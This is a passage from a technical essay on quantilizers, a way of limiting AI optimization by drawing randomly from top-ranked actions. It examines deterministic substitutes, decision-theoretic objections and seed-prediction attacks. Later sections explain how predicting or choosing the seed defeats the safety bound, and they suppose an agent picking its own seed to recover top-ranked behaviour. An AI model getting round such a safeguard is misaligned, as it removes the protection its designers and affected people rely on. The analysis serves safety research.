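Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, prove that best-of-n with a well-chosen n achieves the best possible win rate under mild conditions, and that earlier alternatives do not. A win rate measures how often one response beats another, but not by how much. That may be a sensible measure for a chatbot's everyday answers. However, a program that gives the better answer 99 times and then crashes a market also has a win rate of 99 per cent. The quantilizer's guarantee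 is about expected harm, and the harm from that one crash could outweigh everything else.

### When the top-ranked action has the better guarantee

A random draw from the top tenth usually picks an action that scores lower on the proxy than the top-ranked one. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that quantilizers would lose a lot of performance because they restrict all of an agent's planning and execution, and that they probably wouldn't be worth that loss.

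Whether random sampling is worth the loss in proxy utility depends on how much harm a single action can do. Suppose that in the running example the top-ranked action has a proxy utility of 100 and the top 100 actions average 80. Costs are never negative, and designers know that no action can cost more than m. After subtracting costs, the maximizer is guaranteed at least 100 − m. The quantilizer's expected cost is at most 10, or m if that is smaller, so it is guaranteed at least 70 on average. The maximizer has the better guarantee whenever m is below 30, but if m is 1,000, its guarantee drops to −900 while the quantilizer's remains 70.

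Carey's theorem on bounded losses covers a less favourable situation for the quantilizer, in which actions may also do unlimited unmeasured good. Good done lower in the ranking can then cancel out harm in the top tenth, so all of the top 100 actions could cost the full m:

| Largest possible loss (m) | Maximizer | 0.1-quantilizer | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 70 | 50 | 49 |
| 60 | 40 | 20 | 49 |

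The maximizer always beats the quantilizer here, since both may lose m and the maximizer starts from a higher proxy utility. Imitation guarantees 50 − 1 = 49 for any m, because its average loss is the same as the demonstrators'. Carey shows that no strategy can guarantee more than the better of maximizing and imitating. An agent that chooses which film trailer to show next can waste at most a few minutes, so its designers may as well let it maximize. The trading agent's designers can't rely on this argument unless they can put a low limit on the damage from a trade.

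## Other fixed rules that stand in for a draw

Designers who distrust the top-ranked action may still not want an agent that picks at random. Cotter, Gupta and Narasimhan (2019) point out in *On Making Stochastic Classifiers Deterministic* that programs with random outputs are hard to debug and test, and can treat the same case differently on two occasions.

A quantilizer can draw an action by lining up the eligible actions in order of rank, giving each a length equal to its base probability, and trimming the last one so that the line has length q. It then picks a random point on the line and takes the action there. A designer could replace the random point with the midpoint, a point that moves along the line from one decision to the next, or a point calculated from the details of the situation. If the actions are numbers, such as steering angles, the agent could instead average them.

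### The middle action

In the running example, the midpoint rule always takes the fiftieth-ranked action. Its factor is 1,000, the same as for always taking the top-ranked action, even though the rule looks moderate.

The rule does avoid the million bizarre plans from the earlier example, which take up only a billionth of the line and are nowhere near its midpoint. It also works well when the proxy badly overrates one action. In the bell-curve example, where an error of 20 units pushed one action to the top, the fiftieth-ranked action has an average true value of about 1.2. A random pick from the top 100 does no better, and it is sometimes the overrated action.

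But the designers are assuming that the harmful action ranks very high or very low, and a plan that crashes the market might be only moderately profitable. If the harmful action ranks fiftieth, the midpoint agent does 1,000 units of harm at every decision, while the quantilizer's expected harm is 10 units. If the harmful action is equally likely to hold any of the top 100 places, both agents have an expected harm of 10 units per decision, but over 100 identical decisions the midpoint agent does either no harm or 100,000 units.

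### The average action

Averaging is common in machine learning, often because of the training objective. A network trained to minimize squared error learns the average of the demonstrated actions for each situation. Bishop (1994), in *Mixture density networks*, pointed out that the average of several correct values need not be correct. Machado and Antonelo (2026), in *Diffusion-2BC*, make the same point about driving, where the average may not match any demonstrator's action.

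Suppose a car can pass an obstacle on the left (−1) or the right (+1), and driving straight on (0) hits it at a cost of 1,000. If the two safe routes are the only eligible actions and are equally likely, then:

average of the costs: ½ · c(−1) + ½ · c(+1) = 0

cost of the average: c(½ · (−1) + ½ · (+1)) = c(0) = 1,000

The quantilizer's guarantee limits the average cost of the eligible actions, but not the cost of the action an agent gets by averaging them, which may not be eligible itself. For example, averaging a swerve to the left of an obstacle with a swerve to the right can mean driving straight at it. If no human ever does that, the action has base probability 0, and no finite multiple of 0 can bound the agent's probability of taking it. In this respect averaging is worse than taking the middle action, which is one of the eligible actions.

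Robots do make this mistake. In an experiment in *Manipulate by Seeing* (2023), a robot was trained to push a block past an obstacle using 100 demonstrations, half going left and half right. The policy trained by ordinary imitation pushed the block straight into the obstacle.

Yang (2026), in *ElevateHead*, measured the effect in a simple simulated task. With two demonstrated routes and no hint about which to take, networks that sampled a route succeeded 72 percentage points more often than one that averaged them, though the margin of error was wide (32 to 93 points). The gap disappeared when the average of the two routes was also a working path. Yang did not find the same pattern on the other tasks. In one of them, two averaging networks went from never succeeding to always succeeding when they re-planned every 2 steps instead of every 10, so an agent that corrects itself often may escape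 the problem.

Averaging does keep the bound if the cost function is convex, meaning that a straight line between two points on its graph never runs below the graph. The cost of the average is then at most the average of the costs. Harm from setting a room's temperature too high or too low might have this shape. If so, and the eligible settings are 18 and 22 degrees, then 20 is no worse than the two are on average. But designers can't count on an unknown harm being convex. When an obstacle lies between two safe routes, for example, the middle route is more harmful than either.

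Carey's Hopper agents averaged in this way. They had one network for each of the simulated leg's three joints, and each network predicted a movement of −1, 0 or 1. If a network gave −1 and +1 a probability of one half each, the joint got no force. The human players' keys allowed only those three values, so no player could have made a movement of 0.3, which averaging could produce. Drawing each joint's movement at random would not have fully solved the problem. If players moved two joints either both forward or both back, separate draws would move them in opposite directions half the time.

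Ke, Choudhury and colleagues (2019) argue in *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* that an agent often needs to learn only one of the demonstrated routes. Their method heavily penalizes actions that demonstrators would rarely take, so the agent settles on always going left or always going right. This can fit the quantilizer's bound quite well. For example, if half the demonstrations go left, an agent that copies only those, with all their variation, makes no path more than twice as likely as the demonstrators did.

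### Taking turns

An agent could also work through the eligible actions in a fixed order. In the running example, with the harmful action eligible, it takes each of the 100 actions once in 100 decisions and does 1,000 units of harm in total, an average of 10 per decision. If base probabilities differ, each action needs a number of turns proportional to Q(a). As long as an action's harm doesn't depend on when or in what order it is taken, the average over a full cycle meets the bound without randomness.

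The cycling agent's total harm is also more predictable than the quantilizer's. Over 100 decisions, the quantilizer has a 37 per cent chance of doing no harm and a 26 per cent chance of doing harm at least twice. The cycling agent does harm exactly once, which is a drawback if one accident would end the project.

The bound applies only to full cycles. If the harmful action comes third and the designers switch the agent off after ten decisions, the average harm is 100 per decision, ten times the bound.

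A fixed rotation through the eligible tasks can exceed the safety bound when a task's harm depends on the day of the week. Suppose a maintenance agent does one task a day from 70 equally likely tasks, of which 7 are eligible at q = 0.1. One eligible task is restarting a server, which does 1,000 units of harm on Fridays, when the company runs its payroll, and none on other days. Choosing at random from all 70 tasks would do 1,000/70, or about 14, units of expected harm a week, so the bound is ten times that, about 143. A quantilizer restarts the server on one Friday in seven on average, so its expected harm equals the bound. An agent that cycles through the seven tasks always restarts the server on the same weekday, and if that day is Friday, it does 1,000 units of harm every week. Adding an eighth task to the cycle would shift the restart to a different weekday each time, but the designers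 would have to know about the payroll to see the need for it.

The order of actions can also matter. Suppose one action is harmful only when it comes immediately after another particular action. In the running example, a human would take the two in that order once in a million times, and a quantilizer once in 10,000. If the cycle happens to put one right after the other in that order, the agent takes the harmful pair once every 100 decisions.

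The agent can fix part of this problem by picking its starting point in the cycle once at random. Every eligible action then has a probability of 1/100 at each decision, and the expected cost stays within the ceiling even when costs change with time. But the actions still follow each other in the same order, so the accidents still happen close together. The maintenance agent would have a one-in-seven chance of picking a starting point that makes it restart the server every Friday.

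### A hash of the situation

A hash function is a fixed formula that turns any input into a number that looks arbitrary. An agent could hash a description of its situation into a number from 1 to 100 and take the eligible action with that rank. Its choices would then vary between situations but stay the same whenever a situation recurs.

Cotter and colleagues analyse this hashing method for programs that answer yes or no with some probability. They aim to match the original program's overall rates, such as how often it wrongly answers yes, rather than its behaviour on each case. Hashing matches these rates well when no single case is common. The standard method answers yes whenever the probability of a yes exceeds one half. On five of their six datasets, hashing stayed closer than the standard method to the random program's score on test data. On a law-school dataset, the standard method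 shifted the score by 0.099 and hashing by 0.001.

They also prove a limit on how closely any deterministic method can match the original program. If one case makes up 20 per cent of the data and the original outputs yes for it half the time, any deterministic replacement will differ from the original by at least 10 percentage points on some measure.

For a quantilizer, the number of different situations decides how much the hash can promise. Suppose all situations are equally common, each has one harmful action among its 100 eligible ones, and the designers pick the hash at random from a suitable family before the agent starts work:

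| Number of situations | Average cost per decision once the hash is fixed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 or 1,000 |
| 100 | 10, give or take 10 |
| 10,000 | 10, give or take 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 10, give or take 0.1 |

The "give or take" figures are standard deviations over the choice of hash. With 10,000 situations, the average is close to the quantilizer's, but all the harm falls on about 100 of them, and the agent repeats it whenever one of those comes up. Wu, Chen and Liu (2022) note in *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization* that hashing loses its advantage when nearly all cases fall into one group. An agent that spends most of its time on a single routine decision has much the same problem as one that always takes the same action.

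The averages also assume that the hash is independent of which actions are harmful. Suppose a payments agent uses the last two digits of the invoice number as its hash, and one supplier's invoices all end in 17. The agent then takes the seventeenth-ranked action for every payment to that supplier. Someone who knew the hash could also word a request to make the agent take a harmful action.

A good hash gives nearly identical situations unrelated numbers, so the agent may act quite differently after a trivial change in wording. Wu and colleagues prove that hashing can be almost as inconsistent as possible in this way. One alternative they study sets a single random threshold for all cases. For a quantilizer, the designers would draw one rank, say 37, when they install the agent, and use it everywhere. Similar situations then usually lead to similar actions, but if the harmful action ranks 37th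 in many situations, the agent does harm in all of those. Wu and colleagues propose a compromise that tends to hash similar cases together, although the totals then match somewhat less closely.

### The method of conditional expectations

Computer scientists have a standard technique for replacing an algorithm's random choices with fixed ones. *Derandomization with Conditional Expectations* (Karayel, 2024) describes the result as a deterministic algorithm that matches the average quality of the randomized one. Lecture notes by Harvey trace the technique to a 1973 paper by Erdős and Selfridge and illustrate it with Max-Cut, the problem of splitting a group in two to separate as many of the given pairs as possible.

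Suppose Ann, Ben, Cal and Dee need seats at two tables. Four pairs don't get along: Ann and Ben, Ben and Cal, Ann and Cal, and Cal and Dee. Tossing a coin for each person separates each pair with probability one half, so it separates 2 pairs on average. To do at least as well without coins, the host seats one person at a time. Before each choice, the host works out how many pairs would end up apart on average if coins decided all the remaining seats:

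| Person | Average if seated at table 1 | Average if seated at table 2 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 2 | 2 | Table 1 |
| Ben | 1.5 | 2.5 | Table 2 |
| Cal | 2.5 | 2.5 | Table 1 |
| Dee | 2 | 3 | Table 2 |

This separates 3 pairs. The result can't be below 2, because the average before each choice is the mean of the averages for the two options, so at least one option is as good as the current average. The technique also works for costs if the host's rule is reversed to keep the average from rising. For a plan with 100 two-way choices, it requires computing at most 200 averages, whereas an exhaustive search would have to check 2^100 plans.

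The host must be able to calculate the averages. This isn't always possible, according to lecture notes from the University of Washington, and it is impossible for a quantilizer's designers, who are assumed not to know the cost function. If they did know it, they wouldn't need a quantilizer. They could split the 100 eligible actions into two halves, keep the half with the lower average cost, and repeat until one action was left. In the running example, the half containing the harmful action averages 20 and the other half averages 0, so the first step would remove the harmful action.

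When the exact average is too hard to calculate, Harvey's notes recommend a pessimistic estimator, an upper limit that is easier to work out. The only limit available here comes from the base distribution. If the base expected cost is 1, no action can cost more than 1/γ(a). In the running example, this limit is 1,000 for every action, so it gives no reason to prefer any of them. When base probabilities differ, the limit is lowest for the most probable eligible action, so using it favours that action, much as a heavy penalty on rare actions does.

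The technique is useful if designers can narrow the possible harms to a short list. Suppose they have three candidate cost functions, each with a base expected cost of 1. Under the quantilizer's draw, the expected total of the three costs is at most 30, so some eligible action has a total cost of at most 30, and the method will find it. That action is reasonably safe whichever candidate is right. But with 1,000 candidates, one for each action that might be the harmful one, the same argument gives a limit of 10,000, which is more than the 1,000 units of harm that the harmful action can do.

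## Whether a rational agent has a reason to randomize

The method of conditional expectations needs the expected cost of each option, which a quantilizer's designers can't calculate. Many decision theorists would disagree that it can't be calculated. On the Bayesian view, a rational agent has some degree of belief in every possible cost function, so it can always work out an expected cost and therefore has nothing to gain from a random draw.

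### The case against a random draw

Let π(c) be the probability that the agent gives to each cost function c. By its own beliefs, action a is then worth

V(a) = U(a) − Σ π(c) · c(a)

where the sum runs over all the cost functions. A random draw is worth the average of V(a) over the actions it might produce, weighted by their probabilities. No average exceeds the largest number that goes into it, so at least one of those actions is worth as much as the draw, and the agent can simply take that one.

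Suppose again that the top-ranked of the 1,000 actions has a proxy utility of 100 and the top 100 average 80. Suppose also that the second-ranked action has a proxy utility of 99. If the agent thinks each of the 1,000 is equally likely to be the harmful one, every action has an expected cost of 1, so the top-ranked action is worth 99 and a random draw from the top 100 is worth 79. The draw is still not the best choice if the agent distrusts the top-ranked action. If the agent gives that action a 30 per cent chance of being harmful and spreads the other 70 per cent evenly over the rest, the action is worth 100 − 300 = −200, but the second-ranked action is worth about 98.3 and the draw about 76.3.

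The same result holds in statistics for Bayes rules, which minimize average loss under a given prior (a probability distribution over the unknowns). If there is a randomized Bayes rule, there is also a nonrandomized one that is just as good.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, made this argument in two forum posts of November 2008. One of them, *Worse Than Random* (Yudkowsky, 2008), describes a lock with 160,000 possible combinations. A program that tries 0-0-0-0 over and over will probably never open it, so trying combinations at random is an improvement. Trying them in order is better still, because it can't fail and takes about 80,000 tries on average, against 160,000 for random guessing. Yudkowsky argues more generally that anyone who knows why a deterministic method does worse than random can use that knowledge to write a better deterministic method. He allows exceptions for intelligent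 opponents and for cases where using the knowledge would take too much computing.

The other post, *The Weighted Majority Algorithm* (Yudkowsky, 2008), discusses a case where a proof seems to show that randomizing helps. A program receives yes-or-no predictions from n experts and halves an expert's weight after each mistake. If the best expert makes m mistakes, a program that always follows the weighted majority makes at most 2.41 × (m + log₂ n) mistakes. A program that picks its answer at random, in proportion to the weights, makes at most about 1.39 × (m + log₂ n) mistakes in expectation. With 16 experts, the best of whom makes 10 mistakes, the limits are 33 mistakes for the first program and about 19 expected mistakes for the second.

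Yudkowsky's explanation is that both limits cover the worst possible series of questions, which in the proofs can depend on a deterministic answer but not on a random one. If an opponent has a copy of the random numbers, the better limit no longer holds, even though the program gives the same answers. He predicted that the deterministic version would do better on ordinary problems, where nothing in the environment can predict the program's answers, and a reader who simulated independent experts found that it did.

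The computer scientist Scott Aaronson replied under the post that he agreed that, for any fixed probability distribution over the problems, some deterministic method does at least as well on average as any random one. But programmers seldom know that distribution, and they want their programs to work anyway. In his example, exactly a quarter of the bits in a string are 1s, all in the same half, and a program has to find out which half. With 1,000 bits, every deterministic program has to check 251 bits on some string. A program that checks bits at random needs to check about four on average, whatever the string.

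Bad cases can also arise without an enemy. Another reader argued that a simple method usually has a simple worst case, which is therefore fairly likely to come up. For example, some basic versions of the sorting method quicksort are slowest on lists that are already in order, and people often give them such lists. A maximizer is also a simple method, and its most profitable plan could be one that crashes the market even if nobody is plotting against it.

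### A guarantee for every cost function

The quantilizer's guarantee has the same form as Aaronson's. It holds for every cost function, so it limits the quantilizer's expected cost even for the worst cost function with a given expected cost under the base distribution, regardless of which cost functions anyone thinks are likely. The argument about averages doesn't carry over to a worst-case guarantee like this one.

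Suppose a courier can cross a river by a bridge or a tunnel. One is blocked, and nobody knows which. The courier loses 12 hours by trying a blocked bridge and 6 hours by trying a blocked tunnel.

| The courier's rule | Bridge blocked | Tunnel blocked | Worst case | Average if both are equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the bridge | 12 | 0 | 12 | 6 |
| Always the tunnel | 0 | 6 | 6 | 3 |
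| Bridge with probability 1/3, otherwise tunnel | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The mixture has a better worst case than either fixed rule because the bridge and the tunnel are never blocked together. In the last column, it does worse than the tunnel, as the Bayesian predicted. A courier who has good reason to think the two cases are equally likely should take the tunnel. A courier who has no idea how likely each case is can use the mixture and expect to lose 4 hours in either case.

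In the running example, drawing from all 1,000 actions imitates the base distribution and has the lowest ceiling. It would be the minimax rule (the one with the best worst case) if harm were the only concern. Designers accept a ceiling of 10 because they also want high proxy utility.

There is one belief under which the Bayesian and the worst-case planner agree. Suppose proxy utility falls by 0.2 with each rank, from 100 at the top to 80.2 at rank 100. The top 100 actions then average 90.1, and subtracting the ceiling of 10 leaves a guaranteed 80.1. Now take a Bayesian who is sure that the harmful action is somewhere in the top 100, and who thinks it more likely to be near the top:

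| Rank | Proxy utility | Believed chance of being harmful | Expected cost | Worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1.99% | 19.9 | 80.1 |
| 50 | 90.2 | 1.01% | 10.1 | 80.1 |
| 100 | 80.2 | 0.01% | 0.1 | 80.1 |
| 101 | 80 | 0 | 0 | 80 |

This Bayesian values every action in the top 100 at exactly 80.1, and so values a random draw from them at 80.1 too. No other option is worth more, so no rule can guarantee more than the 0.1-quantilizer does here. Under any other belief about which action is harmful, the best fixed action is worth at least 80.1.

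The objection is correct that, by the agent's own beliefs, some fixed action is always at least as good as the draw. But if the agent settles the tie in the table by always taking the top-ranked action, its guarantee drops from 80.1 to −900, and its beliefs are then its only reason to expect a better result than −900.

The real disagreement is about how far to rely on those beliefs. If designers could put sensible probabilities on the harms U leaves out, they would subtract the expected harm from U and let the agent maximize the corrected score. But the designers who chose U would also supply the probabilities, so a harm that never occurred to them would be missing from both. A Bayesian can reply that planning for the worst case is strange too, since it treats the harm as if it were placed wherever it does the most damage. That criticism is fair when harm is unrelated to an action's rank,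 but weaker when searching for a high score also finds the proxy's errors, as in Taylor's argument from Goodhart's law.

### Before the draw or after it

Suppose now that a rival watches which way the courier sets off and then blocks that route. The bridge costs 12 hours and the tunnel 6. The mixture costs 1/3 × 12 + 2/3 × 6 = 8, which is worse than always taking the tunnel. The two situations correspond to two formulas:

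worst case before the draw: the maximum over c of Σ Q(a) · c(a)

worst case after the draw: Σ Q(a) · (the maximum over c of c(a))

In the first case, the same cost function applies to every action the agent might draw, while in the second, each action gets the cost function that is worst for it. For the 0.1-quantilizer in the running example, the worst-case expected cost is 10 in the first case and 1,000 in the second, the same as for a fixed action. Yudkowsky's opponent, who has a copy of the agent's random numbers, turns the first case into the second by choosing the cost function to suit the action the agent will draw.

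Economists have argued about these two orders since 1961, when Daniel Ellsberg described two urns of 100 balls. One holds 50 red and 50 black, and the other holds red and black in an unknown ratio. Many people would rather bet on the known urn, whichever colour they must bet on. No single probability for red in the unknown urn can justify this preference, because at least one colour must have an even chance or better in that urn. Economists call the preference ambiguity aversion.

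Saito (2014), in *Preferences for Flexibility and Randomization under Uncertainty*, recounts the reply that Howard Raiffa made the same year. A person can toss a coin and bet on red in the unknown urn if it lands heads, or on black if it lands tails. Whichever colour is drawn, the chance of winning is one half, as with the known urn. A person who can toss a coin therefore has no reason to avoid the unknown urn.

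Saito points out that Raiffa works out the odds separately for each colour of ball. It is just as natural to work them out for each side of the coin. The person then holds a bet on red in the unknown urn after heads and a bet on black after tails, both of which they wanted to avoid. A very cautious person might value a bet at its lowest possible chance of winning. For that person, the coin toss is worth one half by Raiffa's method and zero by the other.

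Saito's model gives Raiffa's way a weight of δ and the other a weight of 1 − δ, where δ measures how far the person believes that the coin removes the uncertainty. Carried over to the running example, this makes the worst expected cost

10 · δ + 1,000 · (1 − δ)

When δ = 0.99, the ceiling is 19.9, so even a 1 per cent chance that the harm can depend on the draw doubles it.

Saito raises two further difficulties. In Ellsberg's questions, the experimenter chooses the colour, so the person betting can't use a coin to choose it. And a person who slightly prefers red may not go through with a bet on black when the coin lands tails. The first difficulty doesn't apply to a quantilizer, since it chooses among actions, but the quantilizer or its operators could still refuse the action it drew.

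Monet and Vergopoulos (2023), in *Ambiguity, Randomization and the Timing of Resolution of Uncertainty*, develop a full theory for the order in which the coin lands first. In that order, an ambiguity-averse person finds Raiffa's bet just as unattractive as a plain bet on red. They also describe Eichberger and Kelsey (1996), who gave plausible conditions under which an ambiguity-averse person who likes two bets equally gains nothing by tossing a coin to choose between them. Monet and Vergopoulos find both orders equally plausible in general and think the right one depends on the application.

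Randomizing can also remove only some of the ambiguity. *Randomization and Ambiguity Aversion* (Ke and Zhang, 2020) proposes a model in which nature settles part of the uncertainty before the person moves and the rest afterwards. Suppose the top 100 actions fall into ten groups of ten. Nature fixes which group contains the harmful action before the draw, and after the draw it makes the drawn action the harmful one if that action is in the group. A quantilizer draws from the bad group one time in ten and then always does harm, so its expected cost is 100.

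For a quantilizer, the right order is largely a question of fact, because the proof assumes that the harm is independent of the draw. If it is, the ceiling of 10 holds even if nobody discovers which action was harmful until long afterwards. An engineer who looks at the drawn action and imagines the worst will still get 1,000, but this doesn't change how often such agents do harm. If the harm can depend on the draw, the correct figure is 1,000.

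### What people do

Few people seem to follow Raiffa's advice. Baillon, Halevy and Li (2021), in *Randomize at your own Risk*, showed more than 400 people two bags of two chips each. One bag held a red chip and a blue chip, and the other held an unknown mix. A winning bet paid €10 on the known bag and €10.20 on the unknown one. In one group, each person picked a colour and then a bag. They could have tossed a mental coin for the colour and then taken the better-paid bag, but about half took the known bag.

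People in the other groups made a choice for each colour, and a die roll decided which choice counted. Only 25 to 29 per cent of them chose the known bag for both colours. Baillon and colleagues conclude that about half of the ambiguity-averse people treated the die as a hedge. People seemed to behave much the same whether the die roll came before or after the chips were drawn, although this timing matters a lot in theory.

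In a follow-up, the experimenters filled the unknown bag only after people had decided. Under both Saito's account and Ke and Zhang's, this should make a mental coin toss useless, so people who had been relying on one should have moved to the known bag. People's choices didn't change, which suggests that they had not been tossing mental coins.

Confusion alone doesn't seem to explain ambiguity aversion, though. In experiments by Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang (2023), people partly misunderstood the problem, but clearer explanations made their choices more ambiguity-averse. In *Motivating Mixtures*, Adeney studied bets with known odds and found that fewer than 15 per cent of observations fitted convex preferences, under which a person likes a mixture of two equally good options at least as much as either one. About 75 per cent fitted stochastic choice, in which the same person's choices vary at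 random.

### Randomness from costly attention

If people rarely randomize for protection, their choices may vary for some other reason. *Why Be Random?* examines whether random behaviour is only a heuristic or has a deeper justification. It gives the example of the Go program AlphaZero, which picks the moves it explores partly at random.

Matějka and McKay (2015), in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, explain random choice by the cost of paying attention. In their model, a person can learn how good each option is but has to pay for the information, at a price of λ per unit. The person buys only as much as is worth having, and so sometimes picks the wrong option. The best policy chooses option a with a probability proportional to

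P₀(a) · exp(v(a)/λ)

where v(a) is the option's true value and P₀(a) is how often the person chooses it on average over all the values it might have.

Suppose one of two options is worth 1 and the other 0, and they look equally promising at first. The person picks the worse one about 12 per cent of the time at λ = 0.5, and about once in 22,000 choices at λ = 0.1. If gathering information took no effort, the person would always pick the better option and be better off. The randomness in this model is error that the person accepts because removing it would take more effort than it is worth.

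The formula looks almost the same as the one for an agent with a KL penalty, which chooses in proportion to γ(a) · exp(U(a)/λ). Someone who saw only the choices might not be able to tell the two agents apart. The difference appears when information is free, because a quantilizer with a perfect ranking of actions by U still needs the random draw to keep its safety bound. Only information about the hidden cost c could make the draw unnecessary.

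The theorem therefore supports the protective reading of the quantilizer's randomness when the worst case is taken before the draw. It gives designers a reason to randomize if they want a guarantee that doesn't depend on a prior, but it gives no such reason to an agent that trusts its own beliefs about c. That agent would see each draw as a pointless risk and would rather take the action it thought best. Designers who want the guarantee therefore have to build the draw into the agent rather than leave it to the agent's judgement.

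## What happens when the seed is predictable

Designers usually build the draw with a pseudorandom generator, so the agent's action depends on a seed, s. The action that follows from s is a(s). In the running example, s could be a number from 00 to 99, with each value leading to a different one of the 100 eligible actions. Q(a) is then the share of seeds that lead to action a.

Now let the cost also depend on the seed, written c(a, s). The agent's expected cost is the average of c(a(s), s) over all seeds. If no action's cost depends on s, this average equals Σ Q(a) · c(a), so the earlier proof applies and the ceiling is 10. This remains true if the operators publish the seed after the harm is determined, because nobody can then use it to change the costs.

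A rival who learns s in time can put all the harm on a(s). If the base expected cost is 1, that action can cost as much as 1/γ(a(s)), which is 1,000 in the running example. Averaged over all seeds, this worst-case cost is the number of eligible actions divided by q, here 100/0.1 = 1,000. Describing the actions more finely increases the number of eligible actions, which makes a leaked seed more dangerous but doesn't affect the ordinary bound.

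A rival who knows only part of the seed can still raise the expected cost. If the rival guesses the action correctly with probability p, they can cause an expected cost of 1,000 · p. A blind guess is right 1 per cent of the time, which gives the usual expected cost of 10. A rival who knows the first digit of the seed is right 10 per cent of the time, which gives 100. In general, suppose the rival receives one of m possible messages about the seed. For each message, the probability that the rival receives it and the agent takes action a is at most Q(a), which is at most γ(a)/q. Summing over the m messages gives a factor of at most m/q, so each leaked bit can at most double the bound on expected cost.

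All these figures compare the agent with a person whose choices the rival can't predict. If the rival can also predict the person and set the costs accordingly, the person's expected cost is 1,000 too.

### What an opponent sees, and when

Computer scientists worked out similar distinctions for online algorithms, which must answer each request before seeing the later ones. A standard example is deciding which page of data to drop from a small, fast memory when a program asks for a new one. An algorithm's competitive ratio compares its performance with the best possible performance when all the requests are known in advance.

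*On the Power of Randomization in Online Algorithms* (Ben-David, Borodin and colleagues, 1994) defines three adversaries for such an algorithm. An oblivious adversary knows the algorithm's code but must choose all the requests before the algorithm starts. The other two are adaptive, so they choose each request after seeing the algorithm's answers so far. They differ in how they serve their own requests. The adaptive online adversary answers each request immediately, while the adaptive offline adversary waits until the end and answers them all optimally.

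If the fast memory holds 100 pages, no deterministic algorithm has a ratio below 100, but a randomized one achieves about 5.2 against an oblivious adversary. Randomizing doesn't help against an adaptive offline adversary, because some deterministic algorithm can guarantee any ratio that a randomized one can. The proof treats a randomized algorithm as a mixture of deterministic ones. If the adversary had a strategy that beat every deterministic algorithm, it would also beat the mixture on average. So if the mixture keeps its guarantee, the adversary has no such strategy, and in a game of this kind the algorithm must have a fixed way of answering that always works. The proof doesn't show how to find those answers, and in some games no program can compute them.

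One game in the paper resembles the running example. The algorithm draws an answer at random from a set, and each answer performs very badly on exactly one request. If the set has 100 answers, an oblivious adversary makes that request 1 per cent of the time, while an adaptive offline adversary makes it every time because it sees the answer first.

Seeing earlier actions is much less useful to a rival who must fix the costs of each decision before the agent draws. If the draws are fresh and independent, the earlier ones contain no information about the next:

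| What the rival knows when fixing the costs of a decision | Worst expected cost |
|---|---|
| The agent's code | 10 |
| The code and all earlier actions | 10 |
| The code and the action just drawn | 1,000 |
| The code and the seed | 1,000 |

With a weak generator, though, earlier actions can reveal later ones. *One RNG to Rule Them All* (Prabhu, Gan and Ghodsi, 2026) mentions attacks that recover the internal state of the Mersenne Twister, a widely used generator, from its past output. A rival who does this can compute every later draw, and the expected cost rises from 10 to 1,000.

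### An outsider who predicts the seed

A rival may not need to break the generator if the seed is easy to guess. Prabhu and colleagues examined 13 machine-learning frameworks and libraries and found that they set seeds in very different ways. Keras uses the fixed text "global_seed" by default, while its TensorFlow version picks a number between 1 and a billion. PyTorch normally takes its seed from the operating system's store of physical randomness, but on 32-bit Windows it uses the clock. JAX requires users to supply a seed.

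Seeds taken from a clock are easier to guess than they look. Prabhu and colleagues consider a server that seeds its generator with the time in microseconds. Someone who knows when the server started to within 10 seconds has only 10 million seeds to try, or about 23 bits.

Suppose the agent in the running example gets its seed this way and uses it for a long series of decisions. The rival can compute what the agent would have done under each of the 10 million seeds and discard the seeds that don't match the agent's observed actions. Each observed action is one of 100, so it rules out about 99 per cent of the remaining wrong seeds. About ten wrong seeds are left after three actions. After four, usually only the true seed is left, and the rival can predict every action from the fifth on.

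A rival who can predict the agent's action can do damage only if they can also change how harmful that action is, for example by placing orders that make the agent's next trade disastrous. Many agents do routine work that nobody could sabotage in this way, so a predictable seed may be harmless for them.

Harm can also depend on the seed when there is no rival. A trading agent might take its seed from the last two digits of a share price. If one of its trades is dangerous only at prices ending in 50, and 50 happens to be the seed that selects that trade, the agent makes the trade only when it is dangerous. A human who made the trade equally often, but at arbitrary prices, would do harm in only one in 100 of those trades.

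### An optimizer that chooses the seed

Developers often have the best opportunity to choose a seed. Someone who runs a 0.1-quantilizer with ten different seeds and keeps the run with the highest proxy utility has added best-of-10 selection. The factor in the safety bound can then rise from 10 to 100, by the union bound. An agent that could choose its own seed would have the same incentive, especially if it treated the random draw as a pointless risk. With enough seeds to search, it would always take the top-ranked action.

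An optimizer that controls only part of the seed can do only limited damage. Suppose a sampler turns an n-bit seed into an action, and a fully random seed reproduces the base distribution γ. Out of the 2^n seeds, γ(a) · 2^n lead to action a. If an optimizer sets k of the bits and the rest stay random, 2^(n − k) seeds remain possible. Even if every seed that leads to a is among them,

probability of a ≤ γ(a) · 2^n / 2^(n − k) = 2^k · γ(a)

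The factor is therefore at most 2^k, the same as for a quantilizer with q = 2^-k. In the running example, a three-digit seed can select one of the 1,000 actions:

| Digits the optimizer sets | Equivalent bits | Actions still possible | Ceiling on expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 1 |
| 1 | 3.3 | 100 | 10 |
| 2 | 6.6 | 10 | 100 |
| 3 | 10 | 1 | 1,000 |

The limit of 2^k still holds if the optimizer sees the random bits before it sets its own k bits, because it then picks the best of 2^k candidates and the union bound gives the same factor. The limit can fail if the optimizer sees the whole seed and then chooses which bits to change. With a ten-bit seed, setting three bits in fixed positions allows 8 seeds, but changing up to three bits anywhere allows 176, so the factor can reach 176.

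The order in which the digits are set affects performance. Suppose the proxy utilities follow a bell curve and the digits are unrelated to rank. An optimizer that sets one digit before the other two are drawn can only choose among ten arbitrary groups of 100 actions, and the best group averages about 0.15 standard deviations above the mean. If the optimizer sees the other two digits first, it averages about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, compared with about 1.75 for a 0.1-quantilizer. The ceiling is 10 in all three cases.

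### Is a quantilizer just an optimizer with limited output?

In 2021, a critic argued that quantilizers were nothing new. The critic claimed that a quantilizer with q = 2^-n does as well at any goal as a perfect optimizer that can output only n bits, give or take a constant number of bits. MIRI had already considered controlling an AI by restricting its output and hadn't been satisfied, so the critic judged quantilizers a failure too.

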